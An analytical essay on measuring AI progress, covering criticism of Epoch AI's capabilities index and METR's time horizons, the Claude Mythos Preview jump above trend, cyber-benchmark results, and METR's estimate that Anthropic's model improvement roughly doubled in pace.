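His objection to the ECI begins with the link function. Under the logistic curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts for about as much as going from 88% to 95%. Under a linear link function, the second gain would count for less than a third as much as the first. Epoch AI's researchers compared the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% and found that they fit the data almost equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores. The spacing between models therefore comes largely from the assumed link function.

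Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the overall trend. Replacing each model's ECI with its rank gives much the same result, with a correlation of about 0.97. The choice matters more for small comparisons, such as whether one update was a bigger improvement than another.

He worries more about the benchmarks. People design them to distinguish the models available at the time, so the measure changes as the models do. If AI progress slowed but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability and separated models more sharply, small improvements would produce large differences in scores, and the index might keep rising in a straight line. The statistical model estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models, so it can in principle detect the change, but only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same logistic curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without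 that assumption, the data support only a ranking of the models.

This objection doesn't apply to the time horizon, since minutes do not depend on a link function. Lewis objects to the time horizon because human working time may grow exponentially with difficulty. If each step of difficulty doubles the time a person needs, then an AI that masters one more step every four months has a horizon that doubles every four months, even though its ability, counted in steps, rises at a constant rate.

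Psychologists' data give this some support. The times people take on tests are roughly lognormal, and a common statistical model treats a person's ability as a factor that multiplies or divides those times. METR also found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than outside testers on tasks from maintaining METR's code. So a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a certain group of people. If everyone in the sample had been twice as fast, all the horizons would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same.

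### Hours as a natural unit

Lewis compares benchmark scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror, an image he credits to Lizka Vaintrob. She distinguishes scores with natural units from those with arbitrary ones. Hours of work, an AI agent's profits, and how much faster people work with AI all mean something outside the test. The percentage of problems solved on a mixed benchmark is arbitrary, because its designers could have chosen a different mix. Vaintrob thinks such scores can roughly rank models and show when AI reaches a milestone, but that the shape of their curves means little. Combining many benchmarks may not help much, because twenty that show the same trend might amount to only three independent pieces of evidence.

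By this standard, time horizons are among the better measures. Time is a real quantity, measured on a ratio scale. Employers also pay for labor by the hour, so an AI that can complete tasks twice as long might be worth roughly twice as much.

Lewis finds that defense reasonable but weak. Time horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and early 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers found that AI's effect ranged from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speedup. Hours are a natural unit of task length, but ability and usefulness need not be proportional to them.

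Another reply is that the measures agree. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and a reader of Lewis's essay pointed out that the horizons form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This agreement is good evidence that there is something general to measure, and it helps in ranking models. It is weaker evidence about the spacing between models, because both measures assume a logistic curve and rely heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

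Nguyen and Fithian tested the spacing directly by letting the data determine how difficulty for an AI rises with the logarithm of human time, rather than assuming a straight line. The relation was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

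They also estimated each AI's ability without converting it to time. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched the logarithms of the horizons from the standard method, and did so more closely than the improved horizons did. So METR's chart, on its usual logarithmic axis, works well as a chart of ability on METR's tasks. Its labels in minutes and hours are less reliable, at least for the models of 2023 and 2024 that fell in the flat stretch.

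### Whether progress sped up in 2024

If the logarithm of the horizon is a reasonable scale, we can test whether progress on it has been steady. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight curve shapes, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

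On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves forecast almost as well, so the data do not show whether the change was abrupt.

On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and companies have not focused on these conditions in training. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the change, which makes a bend hard to detect.

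Lewis suggests that changes in the tests could have produced the same bend. About a quarter of METR's tasks are very short, single actions, and most of the others require many actions in a row. As with exact-match scores on long answers, small gains in reliability at each step become large gains on the whole task. Longer tasks therefore separate models more sharply, and steady progress could look faster once models moved on to them, which is about when the bend in METR's data appears.

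The ECI's mix of benchmarks also changed. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills at which reasoning models are strongest. On average, the new benchmarks discriminate between models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. If both measures began to give more weight to reasoning just as reasoning models arrived, the acceleration in one does not confirm the acceleration in the other.

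On Epoch AI's index, the top score among models without reasoning rose only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, then 11.1 points over the next year, up to GPT-4.5. The average of about 6 points a year hides this change. Because the bend also appears among models without reasoning, reasoning models cannot fully explain it. Other possible explanations are a change in the tests, better training of all models, and a GPT-4 score that is a few points too high.

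Lewis calls his explanation far from conclusive, because sharper benchmarks do not distort the index if the statistical model accounts for them correctly. The lack of a bend on WeirdML fits both his explanation and Epoch AI's view that companies sped up progress mainly on problems with checkable answers. The mathematics index is not a clean test either, because it also joins easier benchmarks to harder ones. A better test would give old and new models the same large set of questions, with similar discrimination at every level of difficulty.

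### Tasks as long as a working week

By early 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks, the longest of which took people about 30 hours. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was 66 hours, more than twice that. On November 20, 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

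The table sets that figure beside Greenblatt's estimates from August 2025.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Multiplier a year | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, long-run trend | 210 days | 3.3 | 0.52 |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 | 0.59 |
| Greenblatt, 2025 up to August | 135 days | 6.5 | 0.81 |
| METR's update, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 | 1.00 |

The rows cover different tasks and periods, so they are not a precise record of acceleration. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it acknowledged that changing the pool slightly changes the quantity it estimates. The difference between the update's 3.6 months and the earlier chart's four months is small enough that the new tasks alone might explain it.

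In January 2026, Cotra's median prediction for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40. By November, the horizon had reached a working week, which matches her 80th percentile if a week is 40 hours. By that measure, her median was 16 hours too low. The error looks smaller in doublings, because it is only 0.7 doublings, or less than three months of growth at the new pace.

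The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people's times would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Counting the people who failed a task, whom METR's averages leave out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

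A long-range forecast depends more on the doubling time than on today's level. A 40-hour horizon would grow to a working year of 2,000 hours in 20 months if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in 40 months if it doubled every seven. Getting today's level wrong by a factor of 2.3 would shift the date by only four to eight months.

METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, an error that would affect the doubling time too and that ErnestScribbler could not test for. If the people who did the 16-hour tasks work twice as fast as those who did the one-minute tasks, the range between those tasks would be 10.9 doublings for a single group of people, instead of 9.9. The doubling time of an AI that crossed that range would then be about 9% shorter than the chart shows.

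Longer tasks make all of this harder. Timing several experts on a week of work is expensive, so METR has fewer such tasks and more often has to guess how long they take. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relation between human time and AI difficulty may not hold beyond the present range. There could be another flat stretch, where horizons would rise quickly with little gain in ability, or a steep one, where they would seem to stall.

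How long a task takes people may also be a poor guide to its difficulty when it requires judgment. As part of the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Both results suggest that a week-long horizon on software tasks does not extend to such work, though neither measures how long a task AI can handle there.

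Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons, extrapolated from ECI scores, with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If that ratio were constant, horizons on real work would trail those on the benchmark by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace, but would grow just as fast. Naam found, however, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. This record covers only five months at one company, but if the gap keeps widening, the 3.6-month doubling time describes progress on METR's tasks and overstates progress on the work that AI companies give their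 models.

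## Claude Mythos Preview: one model above the trend

In April 2026 Anthropic published a chart of its own models' progress, similar to the industry-wide charts from METR and Epoch AI. The newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was well above the trend line through the others. Anthropic announced it on April 7 but did not release it to the public, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead, partners who maintain important software got access through a program called Project Glasswing. Analysts have since put the model anywhere from less than one month to seven months ahead of trend, and one popular claim is that Anthropic made more than eight months of progress in two months.

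### Two lines and a break

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes how the company monitors for this. The company's index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

Anthropic's staff plotted only the models that had set a company record, each at its best setting, against their release dates. They chose three different models as breaks. For each break, they fitted one straight line up to that model and another from it onward, then divided the later slope by the earlier one.

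The result depends heavily on where the break is placed. With the break at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. Only Mythos Preview comes after Opus 4.6, so the 67.4 figure depends on a single new score and its date.

That score is also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. If a model gets nearly everything right, the test can't show how far its ability exceeds the test's difficulty. To estimate the error, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Removing whole families of benchmarks left the slope ratio fairly stable. But Anthropic says the choice of benchmarks is its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable collection could give more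 or less weight to what Mythos Preview does best.

### From points to months

Nine days later, in its system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic stated how far Mythos Preview was above the trend. The line through Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that pace.

The first card's steeper slope may come partly from a mistake. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 points and corrected this in the Opus 4.7 card. This kind of mistake can shift or stretch every score, but it doesn't change the slope ratio or the number of months ahead.

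| Unit | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Distance above the trend | 5.8 points |
| Rise since Opus 4.6, starting from the trend line | 8.1 points |
| Time the old trend needs for that rise | 7.1 months |
| Time that actually passed | 2.0 months |
| Months ahead | 5.1 |
| Slope since Opus 4.6, relative to the old slope | 3.6 |
| Predicted 50% time horizon | 40 hours, up from 12 |

The predicted time horizon comes from the close relation between earlier models' AECI scores and the logarithms of their horizons. It is 28 hours, or 1.75 doublings, longer than METR's figure for Opus 4.6. At one doubling every four months, that is seven months of progress in two months. The prediction agrees with the rest of the table because it is the same AECI score converted to other units, so it adds no evidence.

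The lead of 5.1 months and the slope ratio of 3.6 also describe the same point. The ratio is 1 plus the lead divided by the length of the window. With a lead of 5.1 months, a two-month window gives 3.6, and a one-year window would give 1.4. Starting the window at Opus 4.5, 4.4 months before, gives 2.2. (Anthropic's fit gives less, 1.86, because its later line also has to pass close to Opus 4.6.)

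A short window makes the ratio very sensitive to the date. *How good is Mythos?* objects that analysts date other models by their general release but Mythos Preview by its announcement. The next table keeps the score fixed and changes only the date.

| Date given to Mythos Preview | Months since Opus 4.6 | Months ahead | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 24, first wide use inside Anthropic | 0.6 | 6.5 | 11 |
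| April 7, announcement | 2.0 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| May 7, a month later | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| June 9, general release of a successor | 4.1 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

Using the February date is unfair because Anthropic's staff also used the older models before release. Still, moving the date by a few weeks can triple the ratio, while the lead changes only by the same amount of time.

The popular claim of "over eight months of progress in two" comes from multiplying 4.28 by two months, which gives 8.6. But a slope of 67.4 points a year means a rise of 11.3 points in two months, and readers of Anthropic's chart put Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161, a gain of 8 points that would take six months at the old pace. The fitted lines may meet somewhat below Opus 4.6's actual score, which would make the rise look larger. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reads the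 corrected chart as about six months of progress in two. Six or seven months is therefore better supported than eight, and two of those months of progress were expected at the old pace.

In June, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview's best score as 158.91, with a 95% interval from 156.19 to 162.84. Applying an error of that size to the 5.8 points gives a lead of about three to nine months and a two-month slope ratio of 2.4 to 5.3, even if the trend line is exactly right.

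### Anthropic's trend and the industry's

The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale and found that Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's own trend but not the industry's. Earlier Claude models had consistently scored well below OpenAI's, while Mythos Preview was narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt disputed that the analysis was meaningful. thezvi thought it was, but preferred to compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models. He reasoned that it probably has the same weaknesses that had held those models back on this scale, so if it no longer lags, something has changed.

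Naam's chart starts from the AECI, so it is not an independent measurement. *How good is Mythos?* estimates a score of 160.35 by running Mythos Preview's published benchmark scores through Epoch AI's code. Replacing a flawed coding benchmark with a better one and adding a few others raised the estimate to 161.5. The article puts Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead on the AECI but only one or two months ahead on Epoch AI's index.

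Most of the difference between those results comes from the choice of comparison group rather than the choice of index. Epoch AI also publishes scores for older Claude models. Nine of them, from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6, set a company record, and a straight line through their scores rises by 14.0 points a year, with a scatter of 1.3 points. The industry's record-setting reasoning models up to March 2026 give almost the same slope, 13.5 points a year, with a scatter of 1.1. But in April, Anthropic's line was 3.3 points below the industry's, or nearly three months behind.

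The table compares both estimates of Mythos Preview's score with both lines. It also includes Claude Fable 5, released in June, which Epoch AI itself scored at 162.48. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and has the same underlying network as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards.

| Model and trend | Points above | Months ahead | Residual z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
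| Mythos Preview, Anthropic's trend | 4.9 to 6.1 | 4.2 to 5.2 | 3.7 to 4.5 |
| Mythos Preview, industry trend | 1.6 to 2.7 | 1.4 to 2.4 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Fable 5, Anthropic's trend | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Fable 5, industry trend | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Compared with earlier Claude models, Mythos Preview is four to five months ahead on the public scale, close to the five months on Anthropic's. (Nine models are few. Allowing for uncertainty in the line itself lowers the z-scores of 3.7 to 4.5 to between 3.1 and 3.8.)

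AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is not useful for gains of this size. If a discontinuity here means a lead of at least three months (about the usual wait between Anthropic's records) and a residual z-score of at least 3, Mythos Preview is a discontinuity in Anthropic's progress but not in the industry's. Anthropic's own jump was real, even though Naam was right that the industry's best score stayed close to its trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.71 only 16 days after Anthropic's announcement.

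On single benchmarks, a lead measured in months also depends on how fast scores had been rising. *How good is Mythos?* puts the model ten months ahead on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, three months ahead on the newer SWE-bench Pro, and 1.2 months ahead on Humanity's Last Exam. The lead on SWE-bench Verified is so long because scores there had hardly moved for nearly a year. OpenAI had also found that at least 16.4% of the test's problems were defective, which should limit an honest score to about 84%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Anthropic denies that memorized answers mainly explain the improvement, but a lead measured on this test deserves little weight.

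### Hacking, by steps and by complete attacks

The model's reputation comes mostly from cybersecurity, where its lead was larger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

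*How good is Mythos?* had earlier pooled a smaller set of cyber tests and found Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. Epoch AI gives two reasons why the models looked equal in early comparisons. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one partners received in April, and both models already scored close to the maximum on several of the older tests. Harder benchmarks for writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw, came out later and showed a gap between the two models.

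Some of the most quoted results count only complete attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which an attacker takes over in 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 had never finished, but its best attempt had reached step 28. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the number of completed attacks rose from zero to three, and the furthest step reached rose from 28 to 32.

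This is the same effect seen in long answers where every token must be right. If each step succeeded independently, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 96% would raise the share of attacks completed from 3% to 27%.

ExploitBench shows both kinds of scoring on one test. It gives models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and divides each attack into 16 capabilities, the last of which lets the attacker run any code. Anthropic reported these results for four models released after Mythos Preview:

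| Model | Average capabilities reached, of 16 | Complete exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Opus 5 | 10.1 | 99 |
| Mythos 5 | 10.8 | 132 |

Mythos 5 reached 1.9 times as many capabilities as Opus 4.8 but produced 66 times as many complete exploits. Partial credit makes the gap between the models much smaller but does not eliminate it. Epoch AI's index also uses partial credit for ExploitBench and the institute's networks, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain all of the seven months.

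Scott Alexander, in a comment quoted by thezvi, saw the model's hacking ability as another case of a poor benchmark making continuous progress look sudden. He pointed out that scores on one hacking benchmark had climbed from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. thezvi agreed in principle, but replied that sometimes the tasks that matter are the ones an AI can do only above a certain level of ability. For example, a defender cares a great deal whether attackers can run their own code, even if AI approached that ability gradually.

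The evidence of a jump is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organizations were also searching much harder. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improves on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

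### Whether AI caused the bend

An upward bend in Anthropic's trend could mean that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic rejected this explanation for several reasons. It says its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people responsible for the gains it could identify, who had made their advances without significant help from AI. It also says this evidence is the hardest to support in public because the details are secret.

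Any help from AI in building Mythos Preview would have come from older models, so the bend doesn't show how much Mythos Preview itself would speed up later work.

Another reason is that a gain in productivity speeds up progress by a smaller factor. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But research also needs computing power to test ideas, and Anthropic calculated that overall progress would speed up by less than a factor of two. Doubling the rate of progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large, or roughly fortyfold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain would then speed it up by a factor of only about 1.3.

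Opus 4.6 is the more relevant model, since it was available while Anthropic was finishing Mythos Preview. Todd reports that Anthropic's researchers had estimated a median twofold gain from it, which by the same rule speeds up progress by a factor of 1.14. That is far below the smallest slope ratio, 1.86. The staff estimates may also be too high. Todd notes that software engineers in a METR study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them, and METR later suspected that the fourfold figure was also an overestimate.

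Anthropic also followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

A simpler explanation is that Mythos Preview is a larger model. Todd infers from its price, about five times that of the Opus models, that it is about five times as large. He thinks a catch-up with rivals, a fluke or an unusually large training run is more plausible than a research feedback loop. A larger training run would bring future progress forward, but Anthropic could not keep scaling up its runs at that rate.

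### The models that followed

Opus 4.7 came out on April 16, nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as less broadly capable than Mythos Preview, and it was only 1.0 point above the old trend line, or less than a month ahead. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi took its closeness to the line as further evidence that Mythos Preview's lead came from its size. Opus 4.8, released in May, was also on the old trend line, and Anthropic (2026) judged that it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview.

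These models did not set records, so they cannot show whether Anthropic's best model was improving faster. Mythos 5, released on June 9, set a record with 161.29 points, against 158.91 for Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks equals 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the earlier rate. Anthropic concluded that its models were improving at the same rate as they had since Claude 3 Opus, but from a level raised by the jump in April.

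Mythos 5's score is strong evidence against a lasting fourfold speed-up. If progress had continued at 4.28 times the old slope, the model would have scored about 169, above the 165.4 upper limit of its 95% interval. The score is much weaker evidence against a 1.86-fold speed-up, which would have produced a score of about 163, inside the interval.

In July, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and became the first Opus model above the old trend. Its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5, so Anthropic saw no sign of a further change in slope. It called the picture "not conclusive", however.

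Anthropic is more definite in the card for Mythos 5.1, published in September. It describes Mythos Preview's jump as a "one-time event" that moved the whole trend line upward without permanently raising the pace. On the same refitted scale, Mythos 5 scored 159.46 and Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, a gain of 2.5 points in about three months. That is a pace of 8 to 11 points a year, depending on the day in September, which is somewhat slower than before the jump.

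Refitting the index had lowered Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points, so comparing its June score with Mythos 5.1's September score would have hidden most of the gain. The interval for Mythos 5.1 is wide, from 158.2 to 169.0. Continued growth at 1.86 times the old slope would have put the model at about 166, within that range. The best estimates since April suggest a jump followed by growth at the old pace, but the uncertainty is large enough that a moderate acceleration is also possible.

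## Anthropic's progress since October 2025: a step or a faster rate

Anthropic at first saw Mythos Preview's jump as a single step that had not changed its pace of progress. But by late September 2026, its system card for Opus 5.5 estimated that progress had sped up at least 1.5-fold, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In November, after an investigation inside the company, METR gave a higher figure. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. METR based this estimate partly on AECI scores, including those of unreleased models, and partly on much other internal evidence.

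### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending on October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

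Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, though METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore debate the published index scores but cannot check the rest.

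Based on the published scores, the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader judgment of "about twice" also draws on the redacted evidence. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, and it limits the claim to well-specified tasks.

Other reasonable analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic catching up with the industry could also explain part of the difference. In April, its trend was nearly three months behind the industry's. A company that closes a three-month gap within a year makes three more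 months of progress than its rivals, which adds 0.25 to its ratio, or half the difference between 1.4 and 1.9.

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It does not find that AI can yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold speedup of its research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)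 calls it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. The range around the estimate, 1.3 to 3, is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

### One step, one steeper line, or both

A single step in April would also have raised the average pace. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's old trend. If the company had returned to its old pace after that, it would have made about 17 months of ordinary progress in the twelve months to October 2026, a ratio of 1.4. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores could give about 1.6, because the step came in the middle of the year. METR's interval starts at 1.5, so the ratio alone does not rule out a step.

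The scores of later models are better evidence. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models on METR's chart make it untenable to claim a step at Mythos Preview and an unchanged pace otherwise, though he writes that someone who looked only at public models could claim this. Adding the newest of the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports that the recent line on METR's chart rises by 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. From April to October, the old pace would have added about 8 points and the new one more than 14. The difference of about 7 points is at least as large as the error in a single score, so several later models together can distinguish a step from a faster rate, although a single model could not.

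METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This weakens, but does not rule out, the most popular explanation for Mythos Preview, which is that its training run was unusually large. As dprkay points out, METR's statement may be only about the change in slope. Training compute could have grown at its usual rate, with Mythos Preview on the trend and the smaller Opus 4.7 and 4.8 well below it.

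dprkay had Claude redraw METR's chart with different lines and with some model families left out. The table compares the results with METR's line.

| Reading | Slope afterwards, relative to the earlier slope |
|---|---|
| Step at Mythos Preview, old pace afterwards | 1 |
| Step at Mythos Preview, then a steeper line | 1.63 |
| Step, with the steeper line starting ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview | 1.69 |
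| One steeper line from October 2025, no step (METR) | 1.9 |

dprkay had expected a substantial jump with Mythos and then a moderate acceleration from Anthropic's own use of the model. The ten-week delay allows for the time that researchers need to learn to use a better model well and to train the next one. The step with a slope of 1.63 fits the points quite well. It also explains something that is awkward for METR's line. If the pace had nearly doubled in October, Anthropic's best model should have been about 5 points above the old trend when Opus 4.6 came out in February. As far as one can tell from Anthropic's charts, Opus 4.6 was close to the old trend. (Anthropic fitted that trend to Opus 4.6 as well as earlier models, which would hide part of a lead.)

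The acceleration remains even without the Mythos models. The other recent models, mostly from the Opus family, rise by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points of the Mythos line. The two trends cannot both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. dprkay suggests that the Opus models are catching up because Anthropic can now train them on the output of Mythos models, which would be a temporary gain.

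The blogger nostalgebraist accepts that the slope is steeper but doubts METR's explanation for it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist observes that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate until late 2025, when its rate roughly doubled, a change also visible on Epoch AI's public index. If coding agents had caused a new acceleration on top of the old one, the industry's best models might now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company sped up once. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year late.

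This argument is strong against anyone who infers the cause from the shape of the curve, but weaker against METR, which saw internal evidence about causes. However, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, and the report describes one researcher's favored explanation only as a redacted factor other than AI.

### Data that would settle it

Another year of scores would easily separate a step alone from a steeper line, since the two would move apart by about 14 points. Separating METR's line from a step plus a slope of 1.63, or about 25 points a year, would be much harder. Even if those lines met today, they would be only 4 points apart after a year, which is about the error in one score.

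Older data might work better, because the two readings differ most between October 2025 and April 2026. A faster rate would produce a series of intermediate scores in that period, while a step would leave a gap. Anthropic could check by scoring internal model versions from those months, dating each by when its training ended. It could also publish the training compute of the Mythos and Opus models, which would show how much of any step came from size.

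Identifying the cause requires a different test. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's line should stay straight at its new slope, and OpenAI's should not steepen again, because OpenAI has already had its gain from reasoning training. If AI is doing more and more of the research, both companies' lines should keep getting steeper.

### Stretching the top of the index

All these readings assume that a point near the top of the AECI represents as much ability as a point lower down. METR's ratio compares average slopes over different parts of the index. Anthropic's models gained about 24 points in the nineteen months before October 2025 and about 29 in the following twelve.

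At the earlier pace, twelve months would have brought 15 points. So the acceleration vanishes if the upper 29 points represent only as much ability as 15 of the lower ones, which means that the top of the index is stretched by a factor of 1.9. Smaller amounts of stretching remove part of it:

| Stretching at the top | Ratio left, from 1.9 | From 1.5 (lower limit) | From 2.8 (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
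| None | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 1.25-fold | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 1.9-fold | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Stretching of this size is possible. Benchmarks added to Epoch AI's index since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. The statistical model is supposed to correct for that, but if it failed to on a similar mix of tests, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.3. The true ratio could also be higher than 1.9. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already answer nearly everything correctly. Flawed questions can then hold scores down and compress the top of the index, which would hide some of the acceleration.

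The stretching could also be gradual. If every ten points represented 22% less ability than the ten below them, the average pace would be the same in both periods. But a smooth change of scale cannot remove a sharp bend. If the index follows two straight lines that meet in October 2025, progress on the new scale slows by almost half before that date, nearly doubles at once, and then again slows by half. This odd pattern is evidence against gradual stretching as a complete explanation, but only if the bend is sharp. A gentle curve through the same noisy scores would become nearly straight on the new scale.

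Attributing the acceleration to stretching in the index, while assuming that true ability rises steadily, makes the forecast for powerful AI earlier. Suppose that some dangerous ability lies 30 points above today's best model. At 29 points a year, AI would reach it in about twelve months. If true ability rises steadily and each ten points are 22% easier to gain than the previous ten, the index will speed up and AI would reach it in about six months.

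### From faster tasks to faster progress

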